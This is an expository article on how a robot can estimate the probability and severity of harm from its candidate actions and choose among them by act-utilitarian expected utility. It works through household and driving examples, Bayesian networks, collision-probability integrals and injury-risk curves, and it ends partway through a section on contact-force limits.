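# Estimating the expected harm of a robot's actions and choosing among them by act utilitarianism

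## Expected harm and the act-utilitarian rule

A robot that works among people has to choose its actions without knowing for certain what they will lead to. In one method, the robot estimates for each possible action how likely someone is to get hurt and how badly, weighs that against the good the action would do, and takes the action with the best expected result for everyone affected. Engineers usually call the estimated likelihood and severity of harm "risk". The rule for choosing comes from act utilitarianism, a moral theory that Jeremy Bentham and his successors developed in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

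For example, a household robot might be carrying a pan of hot water to someone who wants tea while another person is standing in the hallway. The robot can pass at its normal speed, pass slowly, or wait until the hallway is clear. Passing at normal speed will probably cause no harm and gets the water there hottest, but the person is also most likely to step back, knock the pan and get burned if the robot does this.

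In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) asked how to quantify actions by their likelihood of causing injury or death. He was designing a household robot on utilitarian principles, and he cited 12 million nonfatal accidental injuries in homes each year, with falls, poisoning and fires or burns as the leading causes of fatal ones. Care-O-bot, a robot for helping elderly and disabled people at home, relied on fixed precautions such as duplicate sensors and limits on its motion during certain actions. Cloos regarded this as hard-coding safety and did not expect it to hold up as robots became more autonomous. He also discussed the roboticist Rodney Brooks's admission that robots could not obey Isaac Asimov's fictional law against harming humans because nobody knew how to build one that could recognise "harm" in a real room. Cloos concluded that a robot needs quantities to work with instead of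 an abstract concept of harm.

### From hazard to expected utility

A candidate action is one of the actions or motion plans, including waiting, that the robot compares before it acts. A hazard is a thing or condition that can injure someone, such as the hot water, but it does no harm until an accident happens. The robot therefore needs the conditional probability of an accident given that it takes a particular action. Cloos writes P(Fall|WetFloor) for the probability of a fall given a wet floor. To find the probability of a fall if it mops, the robot also needs the probability that someone walks across the floor before it dries, so Cloos wants the robot to mop when the user is least likely to come through. Severity is a number for how bad an injury is, given that an accident happens.

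Write *a* for a candidate action and *o* for an outcome, one of the ways things might go afterwards. The outcomes must not overlap and must between them cover every case, so that their probabilities add up to 1. Expected harm is the sum, over the outcomes, of probability times severity:

H(a) = Σ P(o | a) × S(o)

Here S(o) is the severity of the injuries in outcome *o*, and zero where nobody is hurt. Expected utility has the same form but takes in benefits as well:

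EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

U(o) is the value of the whole outcome. If that value is the benefit minus the severity, both measured on the same scale, then EU(a) equals the action's expected benefit minus H(a), its expected harm from injury.

Made-up figures for the hallway illustrate the two sums. Suppose a minor scald has severity 1, a serious burn has severity 100, and, for simplicity, the tea is worth the same whether or not there is an accident on the way.

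| Candidate action | Chance of minor scald | Chance of serious burn | Expected harm | Benefit | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at normal speed | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.110 | 0.50 | 0.390 |
| Pass slowly | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.024 | 0.48 | 0.456 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.400 |

In the first row, the serious burn is ten times less likely than the scald but still accounts for 0.1 of the 0.11 expected harm. The least harmful action can also differ from the one with the highest expected utility. Waiting has no expected harm, yet passing slowly has higher expected utility because its extra 0.08 of benefit outweighs its 0.024 of expected harm. Many people would think that a bad trade for slightly hotter tea. The problem would be in the benefit column, where 0.08 of convenience has the same weight as an 8-in-10,000 chance of a serious burn. When the actions have equal benefits,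 the two rankings agree, and the robot can simply choose the action with the smallest expected harm.

As Feldman (2006) points out in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, the word "expected" is slightly misleading, because expected utility is not the value the agent expects to get. Passing slowly has an expected utility of 0.456, but no single trip down the hallway has that utility. Each trip ends with tea and no injury, with a scald, or, very rarely, with a serious burn.

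### Actual and expected consequences

Act utilitarianism is the theory that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better total consequences for everyone affected. An action that may injure someone can therefore be right if every alternative is worse. Standing still is also one of the robot's options, and it can be wrong if moving would have prevented an injury. A burn to a visitor counts as much as the same burn to the robot's owner. If two actions tie for best, both are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick as the classic utilitarians. For them, the good to be maximised was pleasure and the absence of pain. A robot designer can use the same rule to maximise health or freedom from injury instead.

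The definition can be read as counting either the consequences that actually follow from an action or those that could be expected at the time, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the robot passes slowly, and the person happens to faint against it and is seriously burned. Passing slowly was wrong on the first reading, since waiting would have turned out better, but it may well have been right on the second. Rushing past without incident would be right on the first reading but may well be wrong on the second.

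A medical example of Frank Jackson's, from Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, has become the standard way to bring out the difference. A doctor, Jill, can give her patient John a safe drug that leaves him short of the best result. Two other drugs are also available. One would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. In Feldman's retelling the safe drug, B, does cure the disease but has uncomfortable side effects, and he supplies the following values:

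- Drug A: +100 or −100, each with probability 0.5
- Drug B: +75 for certain
- Drug C: +100 or −100, each with probability 0.5
- No treatment: −50 for certain

Drug A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and so does drug C. Drug B has an expected utility of 75. Almost everyone agrees that Jill should prescribe B, even though she knows that either A or C would have the best actual consequences. If she picked whichever drug was most likely to be the best, she would have to rule out B and choose arbitrarily between A and C, with an even chance of killing her patient.

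Slight evidence that A is the cure would not change the advice. If *p* is the probability that A is the cure, its expected utility is 100p − 100(1 − p), which exceeds 75 only when *p* is above 0.875. With death at −1,000 instead of −100, the threshold rises to about 0.977. The worse the possible loss, the surer one has to be before gambling, and choosing whichever action is most likely to turn out best ignores the size of that loss.

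The hallway example has the same structure, with less extreme numbers. In the table, passing at normal speed has a 98.9% chance of causing no injury, and in that case it gives the best result of the three actions. It is therefore by far the most likely action to turn out best, but it has the lowest expected utility.

Jackson preferred expected consequences because he thought a moral theory has to guide people when they act. Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, quotes his requirement that a guide to action be "present to the agent's mind" in some appropriate sense. Jill can use the probabilities to guide her choice, but not the fact that drug A is the cure, which she does not know. Heydari Fard reads these probabilities as the agent's actual degrees of belief, whether or not the agent ought to have them. She objects that a choice can then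 be rational by Jackson's standard and still be blameworthy. Her example is a woman whose watch disappears at work and who suspects the one Black colleague in the room because of national crime statistics.

The objection applies more to the probabilities than to the sum. In the example, the woman only forms a suspicion and doesn't act on it, and a group's share of all crime is very weak evidence of which of six people in an office took a watch. But a robot can make the same mistake. If its probabilities come from crude statistics about groups, it can multiply and add them correctly and still choose an indefensible action.

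The actual-consequence view is also open to doubt, because the actual consequences of the alternatives may not be well defined. Whether waiting would have been better depends on what would have happened if the robot had waited, and there may be no definite fact about that. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, calls the view's foundations "highly dubious" and considers probabilities as one way of rescuing it.

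### Criterion and procedure

Some utilitarians judge acts by their actual consequences and account for the agent's ignorance separately. They distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is how an agent chooses. Peter Railton, whose version of consequentialism Jackson was criticising, held in 1984 that the theory supplies the criterion, and that it is an empirical question which ways of deciding work best and when. An agent may get better results from habit or a rule of thumb than from calculation. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, thinks that consequentialists should recommend a procedure made up mostly of rules.

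Cloos used this distinction to defend his robot. He took act utilitarianism as the account of right action and decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, as the method. A decision-theoretic robot picks the action with the highest expected utility on the evidence it has. Critics had said that act utilitarianism demands omniscience, since nobody can know beforehand what will be best, and that no machine could calculate all the effects of all its actions on everyone for all time. Cloos answered that they had mistaken the criterion for a procedure.

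This removes the need for omniscience but does much less to reduce the amount of calculation, which Feldman thinks it increases. Finding the act with the best actual result requires knowing the real consequences of each alternative and their value, while finding the act with the highest expected utility requires knowing every possible outcome of each alternative, along with its value and probability. He calls this task "double-daunting" and observes that a real Jill would be choosing among at least 24,000 prescription drugs, before counting doses and combinations. A robot can do the calculation only because its designers limit it to a short list of actions and a few kinds of injury over the next seconds or minutes, so it maximises expected utility only as a simplified model defines it.

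The robot runs the same calculation whether the criterion of right action is expected or actual consequences, so the choice makes little difference to a programmer. It does affect how people judge the robot's action after an accident. Both sides will want to check the estimates. If the estimates were sound, someone who uses expected consequences can say that the robot acted rightly and the person was unlucky, while someone who uses actual consequences has to say that the robot did the wrong thing by a sensible method.

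### Moral arithmetic by machine

Act utilitarianism attracted people who wanted to build ethics into machines because it already looked like a computation. Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, asked what the top-level instructions of a free-ranging robot should be, and considered utilitarianism as a way of scoring the situations the robot's actions would lead to. The idea of scoring comes from Bentham. The University of Idaho's *Bentham 1748-1832* lists his dimensions for valuing a pleasure or pain, which include its intensity, duration, certainty and how soon it will come. Intensity and duration describe how much is at stake and certainty is a probability, so Bentham's list already contained the main components of an expected value.

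Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen turned the act-utilitarian rule into a program in 2004 and named it Jeremy, after Bentham. Their full calculation multiplies the intensity of each person's pleasure or displeasure by its duration and probability, then adds the products for everyone affected. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the program, which left out duration. A user entered an action and the name of a person it would affect, then chose one of five levels of pleasure, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three levels of likelihood. Jeremy converted the pleasure level to a number between 2 and −2 and the likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplied the two, added the results for each action and displayed the action or actions with the highest total.

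The scale is far too coarse for injuries. A user would have to enter both a one-in-five chance of a painful scald and a one-in-a-thousand chance of death as "very displeasurable" and "not very likely", and the program would score each at −0.4. That score overstates the probability of death by a factor of 200 and treats death as no more severe than the scald. These two errors do not necessarily cancel.

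Anderson and colleagues made claims about Jeremy's reasoning and did not build it to steer a robot. They argued that an ideal version would do the arithmetic strictly where people guess, treat everyone impartially and consider every possible action. Jeremy itself compared only the actions that the user entered. They soon replaced the single utilitarian principle with several duties, because it could justify killing one person to save five, but they kept assigning numbers to the effects of each action.

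### The steps in order

A robot's planner is the software that generates candidate actions, scores them and picks one. To apply the act-utilitarian rule, it must carry out the following steps, each using the results of earlier ones.

1. **List the candidate actions.** The planner receives the robot's task and its current picture of the surroundings, and returns a short list of things it could do. Doing nothing belongs on the list, as it does when Savulescu and Wilkinson (2019), in *Consequentialism and the Law in Medicine*, set out the same kind of calculation for medical decisions.
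2. **List the outcomes of each action.** This step receives one action and the hazards nearby, and returns the ways things could go, including the case where nothing goes wrong.
3. **Estimate the probabilities.** For each action and outcome the planner needs P(o | a). In the hallway that means the chance that the pan tips while the person is within reach.
4. **Estimate the severities.** This step receives a description of the accident, such as how much water spills, how hot it is and on whom, and returns S(o).
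5. **Put everything on one scale.** The severities come in together with any deaths and benefits, possibly in different units. The result is a single value, U(o), for each outcome.
6. **Multiply and add.** The probabilities and values go in, and one number comes out for each action: H(a) if only injuries count, EU(a) if benefits count too. Because each term is a product, a tenfold error in a probability distorts it as much as a tenfold error in the value.
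7. **Compare and act.** The planner receives one total per action and passes the best action to the motors, breaking any tie as it likes. A moment later the person in the hallway has moved, and the calculation starts again from the first step.

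## Estimating the probability of an accident

To estimate P(o | a), the robot has to predict what will happen after it acts from what its sensors show now. In the hallway, a camera or laser scanner detects the person and measures her position. Tracking software compares several frames to estimate her walking speed and direction, and a prediction model extends that movement a few seconds ahead. The planner then compares her predicted positions with the robot's planned positions at the same moments. Every stage adds some error, so the result is a probability rather than the definite yes or no that perfect knowledge of the next few seconds would give.

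### Four sources of uncertainty

Perception is one source of uncertainty. *Enhanced Probabilistic Collision Detection for Motion Planning Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2025) shows several slightly different estimates of one bowl's position and orientation in a single scene. The method treats the position error as Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution in which small errors are common and large ones rare. This doesn't help if the scanner fails to detect a child behind a door, because the robot then has no position estimate to apply the distribution to.

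The robot's control adds more error, because wheels slip and the robot ends up only near its planned position. People's motion usually matters more, because a person can stop, turn or step back, and the range of places she might be widens with every second of prediction. The robot's hardware can also fail.

Designers rarely model all four sources of error. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) names perception and control as sources of error, but its planner models only the uncertainty in predicting other road users' movements. *Fast Collision Probability Estimation for Automated Driving using Multi-circular Shape Approximations* (Tolksdorf, Birkner and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the vehicle knows its own position exactly. This assumption often makes little difference, because the squares of independent errors add.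 If the standard deviation is 30 cm for the person's position and 10 cm for the robot's, it is √(30² + 10²), or about 32 cm, for the distance between them, rather than 30 cm.

Leaving out hardware failures is more dangerous when the other probabilities are tiny. Suppose the planner computes a collision probability of 1 in 10 million for a trip, but the brakes fail once in 100,000 trips and one such failure in ten injures someone. Brake failures then add a 1 in a million chance of injury, ten times the collision probability the planner computed.

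### A Bayesian network for a wet floor

Some household hazards develop slowly and involve only a few possible states. For example, a floor is wet or dry, and someone walks across it or doesn't. A Bayesian network suits these hazards. It is a graph of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of its direct causes. The robot uses the network to infer what it can't observe from what it can. Cloos proposed such a network for his household robot, along with a map of the house that records the probability of an injury at each location.

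A small network for mopping needs five variables besides the robot's choice of when to mop. Whether the user eats dinner at home affects both what her calendar shows and whether she crosses the kitchen. The time of mopping determines when the floor is wet. Crossing and wetness together determine the chance of a fall. The following probabilities are invented:

- The user eats at home with probability 0.7.
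- Her calendar shows a dinner out with probability 0.6 if she is going out, and 0.1 if she is staying in and forgot to delete a cancelled plan.
- In the early evening she crosses the kitchen with probability 0.8 if she eats at home and 0.1 if she doesn't. Late at night the figure is 0.05 either way.
- When she crosses, she falls with probability 0.01 on a wet floor and 0.0002 on a dry one.

Without looking at the calendar, the robot puts the chance of an early crossing at 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. If it mops now, the chance of a fall is 0.59 × 0.01 in the early evening plus 0.05 × 0.0002 late at night, when the floor is dry again, which makes 0.00591. If it mops late at night, the chance is 0.59 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.00062. (Adding the two periods ignores the negligible chance that she falls in both.)

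Now suppose the calendar shows a dinner out. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is nevertheless eating at home falls from 0.7 to

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28

and the chance of an early crossing falls to 0.28 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.296. The robot can also ask. Cloos suggested having it ask whether the user will be going into the kitchen in the next twenty minutes. Suppose that a "no" brings the chance of a crossing down to 0.02.

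| What the robot knows | Chance of an early crossing | Chance of a fall if it mops now | Chance of a fall if it mops later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her usual habits | 0.59 | 0.00591 | 0.00062 |
| Calendar shows a dinner out | 0.296 | 0.00297 | 0.00056 |
| She says she won't come in | 0.02 | 0.00021 | 0.00050 |

The calendar halves the risk of mopping now but leaves mopping later as the safer choice. Her answer reverses the order.

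Cloos wanted to take the conditional probabilities from experts, case studies and statistical reports, which usually group their findings by age, race and sex, and then adjust them to the user. Injury statistics are a poor source for P(Fall|WetFloor) because they count only the people who fell. The probability also depends on how many people crossed a wet floor safely, which hardly anyone records. In this example, if the true value of P(Fall|WetFloor) were three times higher or lower than 0.01, both columns would change by nearly the same factor, and the safer choice in each row would stay the same. The absolute risk would still be wrong, which matters when the robot weighs it against the benefit of a clean floor.

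A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the same variables at successive moments and links each moment to the next, so the robot can follow a situation as it changes. Cloos would have updated his network with a particle filter. This algorithm keeps a large set of guesses about the current situation, gives more weight to those that fit the latest sensor readings and gradually drops the rest.

### Collision probability as an integral

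Someone walking towards the robot could be anywhere in a continuous range of positions, and the robot has to update its estimate several times a second. Motion planners therefore usually represent her position at a given future moment as a Gaussian distribution over the floor. The mean is her most likely position, and the spread shows how far she might be from it in each direction.

The collision probability is the share of this distribution that lies where the two bodies would overlap. If the robot and the person are both roughly circular from above, they overlap whenever their centres are closer than the sum of their radii. The robot can therefore treat itself as a circle with that combined radius and the person as a point. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, give the general form:

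P(collision) = ∫ N(x; μ_person − μ_robot, Σ_person + Σ_robot) dx, taken over the combined shape

N is the Gaussian density, the μ's are the mean positions and the Σ's are covariance matrices, which describe the spread in each direction. The formula adds the two spreads, so it also includes the robot's control error.

Suppose the robot and the person each have a radius of 30 cm, so the combined radius is 60 cm. The robot predicts that, at the moment of passing, her centre will be 1.2 m from its own, with a standard deviation of 30 cm in each direction. The integral is then 0.0147, or about 1.5%.

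Because the integral has no simple closed formula, planners often use approximations, which can be far off. Paiola and colleagues describe one that multiplies the density at the centre of the combined circle by the circle's area. Here it gives 0.0007, less than a twentieth of the correct value, because the density rises steeply across the circle towards the person. The approximation works only if the bodies are small compared with the uncertainty. Using the highest density in the circle instead never underestimates the probability, but here it gives 0.27, which is much too high.

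*Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) derives a much tighter upper bound. It replaces the circle with everything on the robot's side of a straight line that touches the circle at the point nearest the person's expected position. The circle lies inside that region, so the true probability cannot be higher than the region's probability, which can be found by looking up one value on a one-dimensional bell curve. In the example, the bound is 0.023.

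The same work represents each person's future position by a weighted mixture of Gaussians. The mixture is useful when a person might take either of two routes, such as turning left into the kitchen or walking straight on. A single Gaussian would put her most likely position between the two routes, possibly inside a wall. The robot instead calculates the collision probability for each route and averages the results, weighted by how likely each route is.

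More uncertainty about the person's position usually raises the estimated probability of a collision, but very high uncertainty can lower it. If the standard deviation in the example doubles to 60 cm, the probability rises from 1.5% to 8.2%. With a standard deviation of 3 m, it falls to 1.8%, because the distribution is so wide that little of it lies near the robot. A robot with almost no information about where the person is can therefore compute a low probability, and a planner that relied on that number alone would not make the robot slow down and look again.

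Some planners set a limit on the probability of a collision instead of adding it to a total. *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025) requires the probability to stay below a chosen value and converts this requirement into an ellipse around each pedestrian that the robot must not enter. The ellipse is wider in directions where the combined uncertainty is greater, whereas many other methods add the same fixed margin everywhere. When uncertainty is higher, the robot reacts earlier and keeps further away, but its paths are longer.

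All of these calculations take the predicted distribution as given. The Munich planner gets its distributions from a neural network. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) used the same network in a planner developed in Eindhoven. They found that the network often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident, especially about the first moments. Whenever a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit, they replaced it with a simpler one in which the road user keeps the same speed and rate of turn while the uncertainty grows steadily.

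### Monte Carlo simulation and faster methods

Monte Carlo simulation avoids the integral. The robot draws many possible positions for the person from the predicted distribution and estimates the probability of a collision as the fraction of positions in which their bodies overlap. This works for bodies of any shape and for any distribution the robot can sample from. The robot can also simulate whole movements instead of single moments.

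Sampling requires many samples when accidents are rare. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, a million samples yield about ten accidents. The count has a standard deviation of about √10, or 3.2, so the estimate is typically off by about a third. Reducing that error to a tenth takes about 100 accidents, and therefore ten million samples. A set of only 10,000 samples has about a 90% chance of containing no accidents, in which case the robot would estimate the risk as zero. Even a severe injury would then add nothing to the expected harm, because its severity is multiplied by zero. Importance sampling reduces this problem by drawing more samples from the dangerous region and giving each of them less weight.

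Tolksdorf, Birkner and colleagues timed both methods on a laptop, representing a vehicle and another road user as circles. Each estimate took 56 milliseconds by Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 samples and 0.17 milliseconds by the integral, which they had reduced from two dimensions to one. They point out that a planner may have to check thousands of trajectories in one planning cycle. A thousand estimates would take 56 seconds by simulation and 0.17 seconds by integration.

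The method covers the car's shape with several overlapping circles. Adding up the collision probabilities of neighbouring circles would count their overlap twice, so the method subtracts the probability for the overlap. The circles also stick out beyond the car's corners, which makes the estimate slightly too high. This is safer than underestimating the risk, which Monte Carlo simulation can do.

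Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025) extend the method in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*. They cover both vehicles with circles and use the estimate inside a planner that improves a trajectory by repeated small changes. Such a planner needs to get the same estimate every time for the same trajectory. Sampling gives a slightly different estimate on each run, and the planner can treat that random variation as an improvement in the trajectory. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) also include the severity of the collision in the integral, so that one calculation gives expected harm. To keep it fast, they assume that errors in the other vehicle's position, heading and speed are independent. That is a considerable simplification, since a driver who is turning is often also braking.

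### Combining probabilities over time

So far each probability has belonged to a single moment. An action lasts for many moments, and the expected-harm formula needs one probability for the whole of it. Suppose the collision probability is 0.01 at each of ten steps. Three common rules give very different totals:

| Rule | Calculation | Result | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 × 0.01 | 0.10 | A collision at one step rules out a collision at any other |
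| Independence formula | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ | 0.096 | What happens at one step says nothing about the others |
| Maximum | largest single value | 0.01 | Any collision along the path would also show up at the most dangerous step |

The probability of a collision at one or more steps must lie between the largest single-step probability and the sum of the single-step probabilities, however collisions at different steps depend on each other. In this case, the upper bound is ten times the lower.

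Paiola and colleagues match the assumptions to physical situations. Independence fits falling rocks or a stream of people, where the robot faces a new and unrelated danger at each moment. The opposite extreme fits a stationary pillar whose exact position the robot doesn't know, where any error in the position is the same at every step. They place a boat in a minefield between these two, because each metre forward adds only the risk from water the boat has not yet covered.

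The rules can be far wrong. Suppose the robot drives in a straight line past a pillar that its map places 1.2 m from that line. As before, the standard deviation is 30 cm and the combined radius is 60 cm. The robot hits the pillar only if the pillar is actually within 60 cm of the line, which has a probability of 0.023.

| Rule | Robot checks every 10 cm | Robot checks every 1 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.14 | 1.39 |
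| Independence formula | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Maximum | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Correct value | 0.023 | 0.023 |

Checking more often makes the sum and the independence formula worse. The sum exceeds 1, which is impossible for a probability. The independence formula tends to 1 for any path as the steps become finer, so every path would appear certain to end in a collision. With very coarse steps, however, the robot can miss a collision that happens between two checks. The maximum is stable but too low, because it leaves out positions of the pillar that the robot would hit only before or after the most dangerous step.

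These errors can also distort the comparison between actions. If the robot checks ten times a second, driving the same path at half speed doubles the number of checks. The sum and the independence formula would then make passing the pillar slowly look about twice as dangerous as passing it fast, although the chance of touching it is the same. With a person in place of the pillar, taking longer to pass may well add some risk, but either rule can exaggerate that risk and lead the planner to choose the faster speed.

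Published planners use all three rules. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) describes p-Chekov, which adds up the collision probabilities at successive points. Because the sum is usually too high, p-Chekov reallocates the permitted risk among the points, allowing more where a collision is more likely. The Eindhoven planner also uses a sum, weighted by how far ahead each moment lies. The result is a score for comparing trajectories rather than a probability.

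The independence formula is common in planners that divide the surroundings into a grid and treat each cell as separate. *Parallel Multi-Hypothesis Algorithm for Criticality Estimation in Traffic and Collision Avoidance* (2020) applies the same idea to several road users, counting a later collision only if no earlier one has happened. For each road user, the Munich planner takes the maximum over time of probability times harm, because the risks of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent. To get the vehicle's combined risk from several road users, it uses the independence formula. Independence is easier to defend between road users than between moments, although two pedestrians walking together hardly move independently.

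Other methods do not require choosing a rule. *FPR* (2018) integrates once over the whole area the robot sweeps along its path, which gives the correct answer for the pillar. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) uses the joint distribution of the robot's entire trajectory to derive upper and lower bounds on the probability of an accident. The upper bound is considerably tighter than the sum, and in simulation the method ran considerably faster than Monte Carlo.

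Paiola and colleagues call their shortcut risk density. It adds up the probability density along the centre line of the path and multiplies this sum by the width of the corridor the robot needs. They report that it is either more accurate or faster than some established methods. Like the approximation based on the density at the centre of the circle, it suits bodies that are small compared with the uncertainty. For the pillar, it gives a probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.023.

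### People who react to the robot

In the mopping network, the user was equally likely to cross the kitchen whether or not the robot was mopping it. In practice, someone who sees a robot with a mop may stay out. Similarly, people in the hallway usually step aside for something coming towards them. P(o | a) should account for these reactions, because they are among the effects of the action.

People's reactions to the robot can greatly change the probability of a collision. In the hallway example, it was 1.5% with the person expected 1.2 m away. If she moves 30 cm further away, it falls to 0.08%. If nine people in ten would do so on seeing the robot, the average probability is about 0.2% (0.9 × 0.0008 + 0.1 × 0.0147). A robot that ignores reactions would therefore overestimate the risk about sevenfold. In a crowd, it might find every path too dangerous and stop. Engineers call this the freezing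 robot problem, and Geisslinger and colleagues mention it as a reason why a vehicle has to accept some risk.

Relying on people to step aside can be dangerous. In the example, two-thirds of the remaining risk falls on the one person in ten who does not, perhaps because she has her back to the robot. The robot therefore needs to estimate whether each person has noticed it.

The Eindhoven planner considers how uncertain other road users are about what the vehicle will do next, so it assigns more risk to a driver who has the vehicle in his blind spot than to one who can see it clearly. Tolksdorf and colleagues set this uncertainty by hand at three levels, because models that predict a vehicle's movements from another road user's point of view are still at an early stage. In the tests of both this planner and the Munich planner, the simulated road users did not respond to the vehicle, so the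 results cannot show how either planner would perform among people who move out of the vehicle's way or have learned to expect it to yield.

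## Estimating how badly a person would be hurt

The expected-harm sum also includes S(o), the severity of the injuries in each outcome. A robot should do more to avoid a 1.5% chance of breaking someone's hip than a 1.5% chance of brushing her sleeve. It estimates severity by comparing the predicted accident with the injuries people suffered in physically similar ones, using details such as the robot's speed, its weight and the part of the body it would hit.

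### Grading injuries

Doctors and crash investigators grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable). A bruise is grade 1 and a broken thigh bone is grade 3. Someone with several injuries has a grade for each, and the highest is their Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS) grade. Crash researchers often use the cut-off MAIS3+, which means a serious injury or worse.

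The grades mainly reflect the threat to life, so an injury with a low grade can still disable someone permanently. The grades are also only ranks, so a grade 4 injury is worse than a grade 2 injury but not necessarily twice as bad. Someone has to give each grade a weight before a robot can use the grades to calculate expected harm.

### Injury-risk curves

An injury-risk curve shows how the probability of an injury of at least a certain grade rises with the violence of the impact. To draw one, researchers collect records of how violent past crashes were and whether the person in each crash had such an injury. They then fit the data with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1.

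Geisslinger and colleagues measure the violence of a crash by how much each party's velocity changes. For a collision between A and B, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

The m's are the masses, the v's are the speeds and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the closing speed, the speed of one party relative to the other. The fraction follows from conservation of momentum if both parties move at the same velocity after the impact. The lighter party's velocity changes more.

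Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian. The closing speed is 10 m/s. The pedestrian's velocity changes by 1,500/1,575 × 10, or about 9.5 m/s. The car's velocity changes by 75/1,575 × 10, or about 0.5 m/s, so the people in it would feel a slight jolt.

The Munich planner converts the change in velocity into harm, H, with a logistic function:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

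Here c₀ shifts the curve sideways, c₁ sets its steepness, and c_area depends on where the impact lands. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted these coefficients to the Crash Report Sampling System, a US government database, so that H is the probability of an MAIS3+ injury. They fitted separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They also made the impact areas symmetrical, to reduce a bias in the data against front-seat passengers.

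With invented coefficients of c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.4 per m/s and c_area = 0, the pedestrian's risk would be as follows:

| Speed of the car | Pedestrian's change in velocity | Probability of an MAIS3+ injury |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4.8 m/s | 4% |
| 10 m/s | 9.5 m/s | 23% |
| 15 m/s | 14.3 m/s | 67% |
| 20 m/s | 19.0 m/s | 93% |

On this curve, braking from 10 to 5 m/s before an unavoidable collision reduces the pedestrian's risk of serious injury by more than four-fifths.

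H is the probability of crossing a threshold, so multiplying it by the collision probability gives the chance of a serious injury, which isn't quite expected harm. A death counts the same as a broken thigh bone, and a broken wrist, usually grade 2, doesn't count at all. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoided deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. A designer who wanted finer distinctions could fit one curve for each grade and give each grade its own weight. The probability of exactly grade 3 would then be the probability of MAIS3+ minus that of MAIS4+.

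Slow collisions are common, so they can cause many injuries even if each one is much less dangerous than a fast one. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) cites Tefft's finding that 31.7% of severe pedestrian injuries in a US study happened at impact speeds below 32 km/h. Ashton had found almost the same share in Britain in 1980, at speeds below 30 km/h. Both figures are shares of all severe pedestrian injuries, not the probability that a slow impact causes one.

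Pickering and Burnham instead judge the risk to people inside a car that hits a rigid barrier by how far the front of the car crumples. Their example car can crumple by 59 cm before anything intrudes on the passengers, and they treat any greater depth as high risk. They predict the depth with a model of the car as a mass on a spring, which they fitted to a detailed simulation of a 2010 Toyota Yaris. The model is much less accurate than the simulation, but it is fast enough to run in the moments before a crash.

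### Contact with a slow robot

Household robots mostly move at walking pace or slower, so a curve fitted to car crashes is of little use. A logistic function never reaches zero, so the curve above gives a 0.7% chance of serious injury even when the velocity doesn't change. At these speeds, injuries come from pressure on a small area, clamping, hot or sharp loads, and falls.

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) limits the force and pressure of any contact between an industrial robot and a person working beside it. The limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which each person began to feel pain (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026). These measurements apply to slow, sustained contact. For impacts shorter than half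 a second, the specification allows at least twice as much, because tissue tolerates a brief load better.

A robot can't directly control the force of a collision that hasn't happened yet, but it can control its speed. The specification therefore converts force into speed by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring, the soft tissue, between them. When the spring is most compressed, the two masses move together, and the spring holds the kinetic energy that they have lost. Setting this energy equal to what the tissue can store at the force limit gives the maximum speed:

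v_max = F_max / √(k × μ), where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

F_max is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the tissue, and m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part.

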